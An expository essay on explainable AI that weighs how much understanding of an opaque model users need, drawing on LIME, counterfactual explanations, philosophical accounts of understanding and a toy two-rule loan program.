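# How much users need to understand an AI system for explanations to work

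## Explanations, users and three meanings of full understanding

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to make AI systems, or their individual outputs, understandable to people. Most current work concerns machine learning, where an algorithm extracts a model from data and nobody writes out the model's decision rules. Doctors, loan officers and judges use such models when making decisions about other people, and some of them would like to know what they are relying on. The field has produced many methods for explaining these models, but Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) observed in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* that much of this work went ahead without checking whether the methods gave anyone what they wanted. Checking this requires a standard for whether users must understand the whole system for an explanation to work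 and, if not, how much of it they must understand.

### What makes a model opaque

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if they can inspect its parts. An engineer can print every weight of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) and still not understand how it produces its outputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that even with much simpler models, it is unreasonable to expect any user to understand why the model made a prediction if hundreds or thousands of features contributed to it. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), the limit is time, because there are too many relevant steps for a person to follow before their attention runs out.

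AI systems can be hard to understand for reasons other than size. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, uses three sources of opacity identified by the researcher Jenna Burrell. A company may conceal how its system works, a user may lack the technical knowledge to read it, or the mathematics of optimising over very many dimensions may not match the way humans reason. Disclosure removes the first problem and training removes the second, but the third remains even for experts. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes this mismatch in deep networks. A network constructs its own features, which may not correspond to anything scientists in the domain recognise, and it spreads each representation over many elements instead of keeping one variable for one thing. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled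 Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity in practice, where a competent person has too many connections to check, from opacity in principle, where no human, including the developer, is in a position to understand the system.

Organisations also partly choose how opaque their systems are. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that the organisation using a system picks the algorithm, and that explainable models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones. It adds that an organisation can disclose a system's objectives and training data even when the model is hard to explain. So a user can learn useful things about an opaque model without seeing how it works.

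### Types of explanation

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For a model that predicts flu, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For an image, the explanation is usually a heat map. Attributions can expose gross errors. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, recall a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark common in horse pictures. In another of their examples, a map highlights a person's teeth as the reason for the label "young adult" but does not show whether the whiteness of the teeth or the smile mattered.

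A surrogate model is a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate an opaque one, either everywhere or near one case. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, works near one case. To explain the classification of a text, LIME generates variants of it by deleting random words, runs the opaque model on each variant, gives more weight to the variants closest to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model *g* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

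$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + C(g)$$

Here *f* is the opaque model, *z* runs over the variants, and the weight *w*(*z*) is larger the closer *z* is to the original text. The first term is therefore the error *g* makes in imitating *f* near that text. The second term, *C*(*g*), penalises complexity by ruling out any *g* that uses more than a fixed number of words. The result is a short list of words with weights, so LIME's surrogate is also a feature attribution.

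Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier got 94% of held-out posts right, but LIME's list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would not carry over to other texts. But LIME's explanations have only local fidelity, meaning they match what drives the model near one example but not necessarily elsewhere. A word that matters greatly for one post may hardly matter for another. A list of image patches also cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia is in every patch.

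A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, it might tell a loan applicant that the model would have approved the loan if they had earned a certain amount more. It does not describe what happens between input and output. How well these explanations work for people is less clear than their popularity suggests. Longo and colleagues cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 works using counterfactual methods included any evaluation with humans.

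### From explanation to understanding to goal

One party gives an explanation to another, and understanding is a state that the recipient may or may not reach as a result. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of something, in a context and with a goal. This definition depends on the recipient, so the same list of weighted words could be an explanation for a programmer but not for her client.

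Recipients also read things into an explanation that it does not contain. For example, someone who sees how much income counted in one applicant's case might assume it counts as much in everyone's. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studied such misreadings by showing participants explanations of single predictions and asking them to extract various pieces of information, some of which the explanations could not support.

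Philosophers dispute what it means to understand a system, but a rough division is enough here. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier et al., 2023) distinguishes comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", which is knowing how to do or decide something. Both kinds of understanding range from shallow to deep.

Much of the field assumes that explanations improve understanding, which in turn helps users get something they want. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesized that good and satisfying explanations give users a good mental model (an internal picture of how the system works), which lets them trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. Langer and colleagues proposed a similar but more open-ended chain, in which a method supplies information, the information improves understanding,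 and understanding affects whether people's wishes about the system are met. Circumstances such as time pressure or the stakes alter how well each step leads to the next.

Langer and colleagues also distinguish between wanting a system to be fair and wanting to know whether it is fair. Understanding a system helps a person judge its fairness but does not directly make it fairer. A regulator who comes to understand a biased system can identify the bias, but the system remains biased. When the goal is trust, more understanding can even reduce it, because someone who learns where a system fails will probably trust it less, with good reason.

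How well the chain holds has to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt it. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), an update of the 2018 report, calls the diagram of the chain "deficient" as a psychological model. It cites an older experiment in which operators of a simulated industrial process performed well despite limited and even incorrect understanding, and another in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. It also warns that people can feel satisfied with an explanation while their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. If so, satisfaction ratings and good performance scores cannot simply replace a measurement of understanding.

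Users also gain understanding from sources other than explanations. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) reported interviews with 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and concluded that the simple chain was a "spoon feeding" model. The interviewees changed inputs to see what happened, sat with the developers, and in one case learned more from YouTube than from any explanation that came with a tool.

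### Who asks, and what they ask

What a person needs to understand depends on what they are trying to find out. The 2018 report by Hoffman and colleagues lists ten questions, or "triggers", that make people want an explanation, and pairs each with a goal. Spread over six kinds of user, they fall roughly like this, though anyone may ask any of them:

| Kind of user | Questions | Goals in the original list |
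|---|---|---|
| Operator, who runs a device or program | How do I use it? How much effort will this take? What will it do next? | Getting the task done; trust based on being able to predict the system |
| Decision-maker, such as a doctor or loan officer who receives advice | What did it just do? What do I do if it gets it wrong? | Understanding one decision; avoiding mistakes |
| Affected person, such as a patient or loan applicant | Why didn't it do z? What would it have done if x were different? | Resolving curiosity about the decision or the system |
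| Auditor, such as a regulator | What does it achieve? | Understanding the system's functions and uses |
| Developer | How do I avoid the failure modes? | Reducing errors |
| Researcher | How does it work? | Understanding the system in general |

The fit is poor in places. Someone refused a loan presumably wants more than to satisfy their curiosity. They may want the loan, or grounds for a complaint. None of the ten questions is about discrimination, which *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) gives as a typical concern of affected people. An organisation deploying the same system might ask whether it cuts costs. All ten questions are about the AI system, but a scientist who uses a model to study molecules may care about the model only as a way to learn about molecules.

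These kinds of user are roles, and people move between them. Sixteen of the 18 professionals interviewed by Hoffman and colleagues had experience in more than one role. A developer who applies for a mortgage becomes an affected person, and her knowledge of neural networks may not help her much.

### Three readings of "full"

People can mean at least three different things by full understanding, and whether users need it depends on which they mean.

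In one sense, a person fully understands a system when they grasp every detail of it. Ribeiro and colleagues came close to this standard when they wrote that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is the complete description of the model. No human understands a model with billions of parameters this well, yet people use such models successfully, so users don't need this kind of understanding. Scientists don't hold themselves to this standard even when they could meet it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses how researchers deliberately treat a model as a black box to ignore details they think don't matter for their purpose.

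On a more serious reading, full understanding means grasping the inner mechanism that takes the system from input to output, but not its smallest parts, as a mechanic understands an engine without tracking each molecule of fuel. Several researchers deny that ordinary users need even this. Longo and colleagues suggest that functional understanding, which covers only how outputs vary with inputs, might be sufficient for most users in many cases. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) holds that users can trust a system without understanding its algorithm. That is surely true, but it is a weak result, since people can also trust a system that does not deserve it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) goes further. It holds that when a service robot does something surprising, the explanation need not describe its actual inner workings, and that one the user will understand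 or accept may be better than a true one. This may be acceptable for putting someone at ease around a robot, but it would be a poor rule for explaining a refusal to someone who means to contest it.

In the remaining sense, understanding is full when every user has it, whatever its depth. The interviews are the most direct evidence on this. Only three of the 18 professionals explicitly said that they wanted explanations of how the AI works, and four said that they, or others in such roles, did not need to drill down into the technical details. Yet eleven said that they or others sometimes did need to. The sample is small and consists of senior and mid-career professionals, so the proportions mean little, but the answers make it hard to maintain that everybody wants the same thing. One person's understanding can also be useful even if others don't understand the system. *Understanding-First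 AI Engineering* (2026) says that a system need not serve every recipient and that delegation may be appropriate. For example, a patient can rely on a doctor, who relies on an engineer. This depends on the engineer knowing enough, so the question of how deep understanding must be still applies to the engineer.

### Needed and enough

Whether users need full understanding is a question about a necessary condition, while how much understanding is enough is a question about a sufficient one. The two questions require different evidence. A single case of people reaching a goal with partial understanding, other than by a lucky guess, shows that full understanding was not necessary for that goal. Showing that a partial level is sufficient requires evidence that people at that level succeed reliably over a stated range of situations.

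A reader who sees "Posting" and "Host" on the newsgroup classifier's word list can reject the classifier without knowing that it is a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) or how such a machine draws its boundaries. So for the goal of spotting that this classifier is unfit, she needs neither every detail nor the mechanism. But a list of words may not be enough to spot other unfit classifiers. She succeeded here because the fault happened to show up as words and she already knew that message headers have no bearing on religion. One visible fault is enough to reject a classifier, but approving one requires some assurance that it has no hidden faults. If a model sorted photographs by their overall tint, for example, a list of image patches might show nothing wrong, and she might approve it.

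Similarly, the operators of the simulated industrial process performed well with partly mistaken ideas about it, so they did not need a correct understanding to run it. Their success does not show which of their ideas helped them, or whether those ideas would have helped them handle a breakdown that the simulation left out.

Understanding is therefore sufficient only for a given user, goal and range of situations, and someone has to decide how reliable is reliable enough. Langer and colleagues expect less understanding to be enough when little is at stake. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* proposes that designers write an "understanding requirement" for each system, stating who should understand what, in what scope and depth, and what would count as evidence that they do. For an engineer who is debugging, the evidence might be that she can locate a fault and justify a repair from logs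 and tests. A committee that governs the same system might instead have to distinguish technical evidence from contested policy choices, which the engineer's test would not measure.

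## What it means to understand a system

Any requirement that people understand a system depends on some view of what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. Most of them have had scientific understanding in mind, such as understanding why things fall or how a species evolved. Like these subjects, a large AI model is too complicated to take in whole, so their dispute applies fairly well to AI.

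### Knowing an explanation or being able to use one

In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) divides accounts of understanding into two camps. One camp, in which he puts Carl Hempel, Wesley Salmon and Kareem Khalifa, holds that understanding something means knowing a correct explanation of it. On this view, a person understands why planes fly if she knows a correct explanation, perhaps one that uses Bernoulli's principle about the pressure of moving air. Similarly, a user would understand an AI system's refusal if she knew the correct explanation of it, regardless of what she could do with that knowledge.

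The other camp takes understanding to be an ability. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks say that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an intelligible theory of it, and that a theory is intelligible to people who can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. Someone who sees straight away that heating a sealed can of gas will raise the pressure inside finds the theory of gases intelligible in this sense. Daniel Wilkenfeld requires less than this, only a mental representation that the person could adjust in small ways to draw useful inferences about the thing or manipulate it. How useful the inferences must be depends on the context.

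The two camps usually agree about who understands what, because people who know an explanation can normally do something with it. When they can't, the ability camp seems right. A student who has memorised the sentence "gravitational acceleration depends on net force, not mass" arguably knows a correct explanation, but many philosophers would hesitate to say that he understands it. Kelp discusses three further cases that count against one camp or the other.

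One case comes from Galileo. If heavy stones fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. It can't do both, so how fast things fall can't depend on their mass. Someone who follows this argument seems to understand why mass makes no difference. Yet the philosopher Peter Lipton, from whom Kelp takes the case, argued that she has no explanation, because showing that the alternative is impossible doesn't directly answer why. Kelp adds that she has no theory of falling either, only a constraint on such theories, so the case also counts against de Regt and Dieks. Wilkenfeld's account fits the case better, because she finds the contradiction by picturing the tied stones first as one body and then as two.

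Khalifa replies by treating knowledge of a good and correct explanation as the ideal, and measuring lesser understanding by how close it comes to the benefits of having one. Kelp answers with the example of a student who learns from a reliable source that acceleration depends on the net force on a body. Later she hears Aristotle's rival explanation, which makes acceleration depend on mass, and can't tell which to accept. Then she learns Galileo's argument and can reject Aristotle's explanation. Her understanding has improved, although she still knows the same explanation. Khalifa holds that anyone who knows an explanation can already rule out its rivals, and that someone who can't has only made a lucky guess. That seems too strict, since people often learn explanations from teachers without learning what is wrong with every alternative. A loan officer could easily end up in the student's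 position. If a developer tells her why the model refused someone, and a colleague then offers a different and equally plausible explanation, she may know the right one and still be unable to defend it.

Kelp's next case is an objection to Wilkenfeld. Someone makes up a very detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from marine pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can correct small errors in the story and draw many inferences from it, so she has a representation that she can manipulate, but inventing it has taught her nothing about how elephants evolved. Adding a requirement of truth doesn't fix this. Kelp lets us suppose that the story happens to be entirely accurate, and she still doesn't understand how elephants evolved, because she has no reason to believe it.

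Philosophers disagree about how far understanding can depend on luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a case by Jonathan Kvanvig in which a dyslexic man reads a history book full of errors and happens to misread every error as a truth. Kvanvig thinks the man could come to understand the history, but several others find this implausible. Even Kvanvig requires that the man's view fit the evidence he has, and the elephant storyteller has no evidence.

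The elephant story is relevant to AI because it is easy to produce a fluent account of a model that has nothing to do with how the model works. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, discusses a proposal to have AI systems produce plausible rationales in ordinary language, much as people make up reasons on the spot when someone presses them. A user could question such a rationale, apply it to new cases and feel well informed, yet be no better placed than the storyteller.

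The last case is an omniscient being that knows every fact, including which facts follow from which, but can't draw inferences, make predictions or manipulate its representations. Kelp finds it plausible that this being understands everything, in which case understanding can't require an ability to manipulate representations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that those who think understanding requires such an ability can deny that the being understands everything. Anyone who already thinks understanding takes more than knowing facts has no reason to grant that it understands anything.

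Kelp's own account, on which understanding is well-connected knowledge and comes in degrees, draws on both views. The disagreement between them makes little difference to users of AI. The being can do without inference because it already has every answer, but a person who will meet new inputs needs the ability to work the answers out. The elephant case shows that this ability must also rest on evidence about the system. So for practical purposes, it seems reasonable to judge whether someone understands a system by checking what she can work out about it and where her beliefs about it came from.

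### Three kinds of understanding and one small classifier

People can understand different things about the same system. Understanding-why is understanding why the system produced one output, such as why a bank's system refused a particular applicant. Objectual understanding covers the whole system and how its parts relate to each other. Functional understanding covers only how outputs vary with inputs.

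Psychologists use "functional" to describe an understanding of purposes. In Páez's example, an alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, which is the mechanism, and also because its owner set it to wake her, which is its function. Páez extends the term to AI models, where it includes the relation that matters here, between a model's input features and its decisions.

A toy example makes the differences easier to see. A bank decides on loans with a program that contains two rules:

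1. Refuse anyone who has missed a loan payment in the past year.
2. Approve anyone who earns at least $40,000 a year, and refuse anyone who earns less.

The program checks the rules in this order and stops as soon as one settles the case. Maria earns $35,000 and missed a payment in March, so the program refuses her.

A clerk at the bank understands why the program refused Maria. He knows that it refused her because of the missed payment and would have done so at any income, but he has never heard of the second rule. A broker has functional understanding. He has never seen either rule, but he has sent in several hundred applications from people who earn up to $300,000. He has noticed that people with clean records get the loan if they earn at least $40,000 and that people with a missed payment never get it. The programmer who wrote the system has objectual understanding, because she knows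 both rules and the order in which they run.

| Question | Clerk (understanding-why) | Broker (functional) | Programmer (objectual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a raise have got Maria the loan? | No | No, at least up to $300,000 | No |
| Would a clean record have got her the loan? | Can't say | No, she earns too little | No, she earns too little |
| Would someone with a missed payment and an income of $2 million get a loan? | No | Can't say, having seen nobody like that | No |
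| The program has begun to approve people with missed payments. What might have gone wrong? | Can't say | Sees that the pattern has changed, but not why | Someone may have swapped the two rules |

The programmer can answer the last question because she knows how the parts fit together. If the income rule runs first, it settles every case, and the program never reaches the rule about missed payments. The other two don't know that the rules run in an order, or that the order can be wrong. But the programmer's understanding is also limited, because she can't learn from the rules why the bank chose $40,000 or whether the people it refuses would have paid the money back.

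It is hard to say whether the clerk or the broker understands the system better. Maria would be better off asking the broker, who can tell her that she needs both a year without missed payments and another $5,000. If she relies on the clerk, she may wait until the missed March payment drops off her record, apply again, and be refused again. But the clerk knows that no income makes up for a missed payment, which the broker can only guess.

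Páez would say that the clerk's trouble is typical. He gives the example of someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet and knows nothing else about it. This person knows why the planet is warming, but he can't say how another eruption on the scale of Krakatoa would affect temperatures, because he lacks any wider grasp of the atmosphere. Páez follows the philosopher Stephen Grimm in concluding that understanding-why is a local variety of objectual understanding, and that understanding a decision requires some objectual understanding of the model that made it. The clerk fits this rather well, since he knows only one of the program's rules and can't answer questions about Maria's refusal that go beyond it.

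Philosophers disagree about how much of this wider grasp a person needs to understand why something happened. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills requires six abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Bradford Skow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, denies that someone understands why litmus paper turned red if she knows only that it touched acid. She would also have to know how acid turns it red. Others reply that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook who knows that his eyes are watering because he is chopping onions seems to understand why perfectly well, even if he knows no chemistry. A third view is that the cook does understand, but not very much.

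The third view seems the most useful for AI, because it lets us ask what a little understanding is good for. With as much understanding as the clerk has, Maria would know not to ask her boss for a raise just to get this loan, but she wouldn't know when to apply again.

### Whether understanding can rest on falsehoods

Everything the programmer believes about her program is true. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and people who want to understand one often rely on simplified accounts that are partly false. So it matters whether a partly false account can give someone understanding at all. Longo and colleagues describe a spectrum of three positions on this question.

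On the strict position, only true explanations provide understanding. This is most convincing in examples like one by Duncan Pritchard, which both Páez and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discuss. A man believes his house burned down because of arson, when the real cause was faulty wiring. He obviously doesn't understand why it burned down. But if strictness means that every belief about a subject must be true, then an expert who is wrong about one minor detail doesn't understand her field, and hardly anyone understands any subject.

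The intermediate position, which Kvanvig holds, allows false beliefs at the edges of a subject as long as the central ones are true. This fits the expert, but it is hard to say which beliefs are central. Catherine Elgin has pointed out that the position also denies understanding to people who seem to have some. A second grader who thinks that humans descended from apes has a central belief that is strictly false, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that wasn't strictly an ape. Elgin thinks the child still has some grasp of evolution, and certainly a better one than a child who thinks humans didn't evolve. Similarly, Copernicus was wrong that the Earth moves in a circle around the sun, but his theory was a large advance in understanding over the one it replaced.

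Elgin therefore takes the permissive position that someone can understand a subject even if some of their central beliefs about it are false. Linda Zagzebski goes at least as far, and suggests that the truth can hinder understanding when it is too complicated to take in. But if truth hardly matters, a coherent drug-induced delusion could count as understanding, and two people could understand a subject equally well while each denied everything the other believed about it. It would also be hard to explain why students who fail an exam say they only thought they understood the material.

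Páez leans towards the permissive side and thinks that even understanding-why can survive falsehood. His example is an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. The theory is strictly false, but it would be absurd to say that she can't understand why the bridge fell, since she can use it to get the right answers about bridges and find the beam that failed. The man with the burned house, however, is wrong about the one thing he wants to know. If he acted on his false belief, he would report a crime and leave the wiring alone. How much damage a falsehood does therefore seems to depend on whether it changes the answers to the questions someone is asking, which is very close to what Elgin means when she calls some models "true enough" for a purpose.

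The loan program shows how this can work with a surrogate model. Let *x* be an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, and let *m* be 1 if she has missed a payment and 0 if she hasn't. The broker could sum up everything he has seen in a single score:

$$\text{approve if } x - 1000m \ge 40$$

For applicants with clean records, the score is just their income, and the cut-off is $40,000. For applicants with a missed payment, the formula requires an income of at least $1,040,000, so it rejects any such applicant the broker is likely to meet. It gives the same decision as the program for every applicant who earns less than $1,040,000. But it misdescribes how the program works, because it lets a high enough income make up for a missed payment, which the program never does.

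*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to make "true enough" more exact. It treats explanations in general as surrogate models that people build to answer chosen questions about a system. Whoever wants an explanation first settles which questions matter and how much, and then measures how far the surrogate's answers are from the system's. In a simple version, the error of a surrogate is

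$$\sum_{q} \mu(q)\, D\bigl(a(q), s(q)\bigr)$$

where *a*(*q*) is the true answer to question *q*, *s*(*q*) is the surrogate's answer, *D* is the size of the gap between them, and *μ*(*q*) is the weight of the question. If the broker only asks who will get a loan, and all his clients earn less than a million dollars, the error of his formula is zero. If he asks whether income can ever make up for a missed payment, it isn't. And when the error is zero, his questions can't tell him which of the two he is dealing with, the rules or the score. He would have to ask something else to find out.

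Critics of surrogate models think this concedes the main point. A surrogate calculates differently from the model it imitates, and it sometimes gives different outputs. If a simple surrogate always gave the same outputs, people could use it instead of the opaque model. The critics therefore call its explanation a rationalisation, which fits the decision but doesn't describe what produced it. Worse, they say, it leaves people thinking they now understand the model, as anyone would who mistook the broker's formula for the bank's actual procedure.

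The best reply is that scientists routinely learn a great deal from false models. The ideal gas law treats a gas as if its molecules didn't attract each other, although they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Strevens holds that this helps because setting those forces to zero shows that they make no difference to the behaviour in question. Other false assumptions help by removing factors that do make a difference. For example, biologists who want to know why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours can model the bats as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but the model isolates the long-run benefit of returning favours, which would be hard to see in a real colony.

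LIME simplifies in similar ways. Its explanations are short enough to read, and they grey out most of a photograph to show which parts made little difference to the label. They also cover only small changes to the input, which are often the ones people care about. A loan applicant, for example, would rather know the effect of a slightly higher income than of a vastly higher one.

This reply is right that a surrogate can differ from the model and still help someone understand it, but that doesn't show that any particular surrogate does. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, and they have a more complicated equation for some of those cases. But people who read a surrogate's output often don't know where it stops matching the model. Different methods can also identify different features as most important for the same decision, so the user has no obvious way to tell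 which simplification is harmless.

The user's beliefs about the surrogate also matter. Pritchard has suggested that a scientist can work with the ideal gas law without holding any false belief, because she accepts it as a useful fiction. If she took it as literally true, her understanding of gases would be flawed. By the same reasoning, the formula *x* − 1000*m* would mislead a broker who thinks it is the bank's method, but not one who treats it as a summary of ordinary cases.

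Páez makes a similar point with subway maps, which distort distances but must get the lines, stations and intersections right. He wants surrogates to be as faithful as possible, with their limitations fully disclosed. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that explanations fitted to a model after the fact can give objectual understanding of the model in a weak sense that tolerates some falsehood, but can't explain why the model behaves as it does.

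### The case against functional understanding

Páez tolerates falsehood but is much more critical of functional understanding. He says that aiming for it means, to some extent, giving up on explaining why a model does what it does and trusting it like an oracle.

He argues that a model with a good record may have learned patterns that hold in past data but won't hold in future data, so its past reliability can't justify trusting it. He also argues that methods aimed at functional understanding are more likely to produce explanations that fit what users want to hear, and so oversimplify. In his view, nobody can assign blame for a harmful decision from the model's past accuracy alone. He adds that changing inputs and watching the outputs only gives people generalisations from a few trials, whereas real reasoning about what would have happened depends on knowing how the model works.

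The broker's case supports the last of these. He can't say what would happen at $2 million, because nothing in his experience distinguishes the two rules from the score, but he could find out by sending in a test application. People who can freely try the input they care about don't need a theory to know the output. The argument is stronger when they can't try it, either because there are too many possible inputs or because the question is about a change to the system itself.

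The worry about future data is real, but it doesn't clearly favour knowledge of the mechanism. Páez counts LIME among the functional methods, and LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". The programmer can know both of her rules by heart and still have no idea whether missed payments will predict defaults in a recession, because for that she needs to know about borrowers. She learns what the model relies on by understanding the mechanism, but a functional method can sometimes reveal that too.

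When Páez discusses blame, he describes someone who knows only how accurate the model has been, which is less than functional understanding. The broker knows which applicants the program refuses, and he could show that it turns down everyone who earns less than $40,000. But if someone had swapped the rules, he couldn't find out who was responsible. So Páez seems right that finding a fault often takes some objectual understanding, but less convincing when he suggests that people without it know only the model's track record.

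He also grants in a footnote that the owners and users of a system that recommends books or films may be satisfied with accurate suggestions, since looking for the mechanism isn't worth their effort. He doesn't extend this exception to the developers. It brings his paper closer to the manifesto he co-wrote with Longo and colleagues, which suggests that functional understanding might be enough for most users. The manifesto makes that suggestion in a single sentence and doesn't argue for it there. The words "might" and "most" also allow for many exceptions, so the suggestion could hold for film recommendations but not for parole decisions. Neither text gives evidence about when functional understanding is enough.

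### Feeling that you understand

People are often poor judges of whether they have any of these kinds of understanding. In the 1960s, Hempel noted that a bad explanation can resolve someone's puzzlement and leave them satisfied, so he was reluctant to tie explanation closely to understanding. Decades later, De Regt responded by separating the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and arguing that people can have either without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this distinction with helping to revive the topic.

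The best-known evidence that people's sense of understanding can differ from their actual understanding is a set of experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. The researchers taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

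Their ratings fell. Most people had believed they could explain more than they could, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion was not just ordinary overconfidence. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists are prone to it in their own work.

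*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one cause may be that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce what it does. Ordinary language makes this mistake easy. Someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker may ask "How does this work?" when she wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry the sound. The same confusion can arise with AI. Our broker might say that he knows how the loan program works when he is thinking of the hundreds of times he has predicted it correctly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mentions another possible cause, that people count what they could easily look up as something they already know. It predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI make looking things up easier.

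The meaning of the drop in ratings is less clear than it first seemed. It is usually taken to show that people who try to explain a zipper discover gaps in their knowledge of zippers. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by having 240 people rate how well they understood six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the explained device (*t*(239) = −4.62, much more than chance would plausibly produce), but they also fell for the devices people hadn't explained. After trying to explain a zipper, people even thought they knew less about how snow forms.

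Repetition might explain some of this, since people tend to give lower ratings the second time they answer a question about themselves. Meyers and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments, with 327 and 264 participants, in which a comparison group explained nothing. Explaining one thing still lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things, so at least part of the drop looks like a general loss of confidence. That can't easily explain why Rozenblit and Keil found a larger drop for mechanisms than for facts, so it doesn't refute the illusion. But a person's second rating doesn't precisely measure what she knows.

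This makes it hard to tell whether an explanation of an AI system has worked. If researchers ask users how well they understand the system, users will probably overrate their understanding. If researchers have them explain something first, their ratings will drop whether or not the system's explanation was any good. It would be safer to ask questions with right answers, like the ones about Maria's loan.

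## The argument that the goal sets the depth needed

Which questions a person should be able to answer about a system depends on what she wants to do. Maria wants a loan, so she needs to know what would get her one. She has no use for knowing what went wrong if the program starts approving people with missed payments, but the programmer does. Several researchers generalise from cases like this and hold that a user's goal sets how deeply she needs to understand a system. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

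1. People want explanations of an AI system as a means to some further end, such as getting a loan or repairing a fault.
2. Whether a means is fitting depends on the end.
3. Different users have different ends.
4. Therefore no single kind of explanation, and no single depth of understanding, is right for every user.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow without the further assumption that users' goals call for different depths of understanding. Users with different goals might all need the same depth, just as people going to work and people going to the beach can take the same bus. The loan program example supports the assumption, since the clerk's one rule was enough to tell Maria not to count on a raise, but only the programmer could have found the swapped rules.

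The argument's conclusion is also only about the least understanding each person needs, not about whether deeper understanding is bad for anyone. The programmer could answer every question that the clerk or the broker could, so everyone might as well have her understanding if it took no effort to acquire. The minimum matters because understanding takes time and training, and because nobody can fully understand a large neural network.

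### Topic, stakeholder, goal and instrument

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, develops the argument using means-end epistemology, the view that ways of forming beliefs should be judged by whether they serve a person's aims. In his example, Anne wants to hold only true beliefs. She thinks a bank refused her a loan because of her low salary, then learns that the actual reason was that two digits of her salary were swapped on her application. She ought to revise her belief because doing so serves her aim.

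This rests on the principle that someone with such an aim ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that aim. By this principle, a hospital is mistaken if it knows an explanation would help its doctors but sees no reason to provide it. A regulator is also mistaken if it demands heat maps for everyone, including people whom the maps don't help.

Buchholz describes explanations of AI systems with four variables. The *topic* is what someone explains, the *stakeholder* is the person who receives the explanation, the *goal* is what the explanation is for, and the *instrument* is the method that produces it. He claims that the topic, stakeholder and goal determine which instruments are suitable. The more precisely we specify these three, the fewer instruments remain, although there are usually several.

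The topic matters even when the stakeholder stays the same. Buchholz compares two methods that write short explanations for users. One explains why a bird classifier labels a photograph a Western Grebe by citing the bird's "long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye", which are visible features that distinguish the species from similar ones. The other explains a self-driving car's actions, for example by writing that the car is moving forward because there are no other cars in its lane. It derives this sentence from the parts of the camera image that carried most weight in the driving software. The two explanations read much alike, but the first shows how the picture fits the label, while the second describes the internal state of the software. A user who wanted to know how the bird classifier works internally would learn little from the first explanation.

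For the same reason, Buchholz thinks it isn't enough to ask who wants the explanation. A loan applicant with an interest in machine learning might ask why the bank refused her and also how its system works. She needs a different explanation for each question because they are about different topics.

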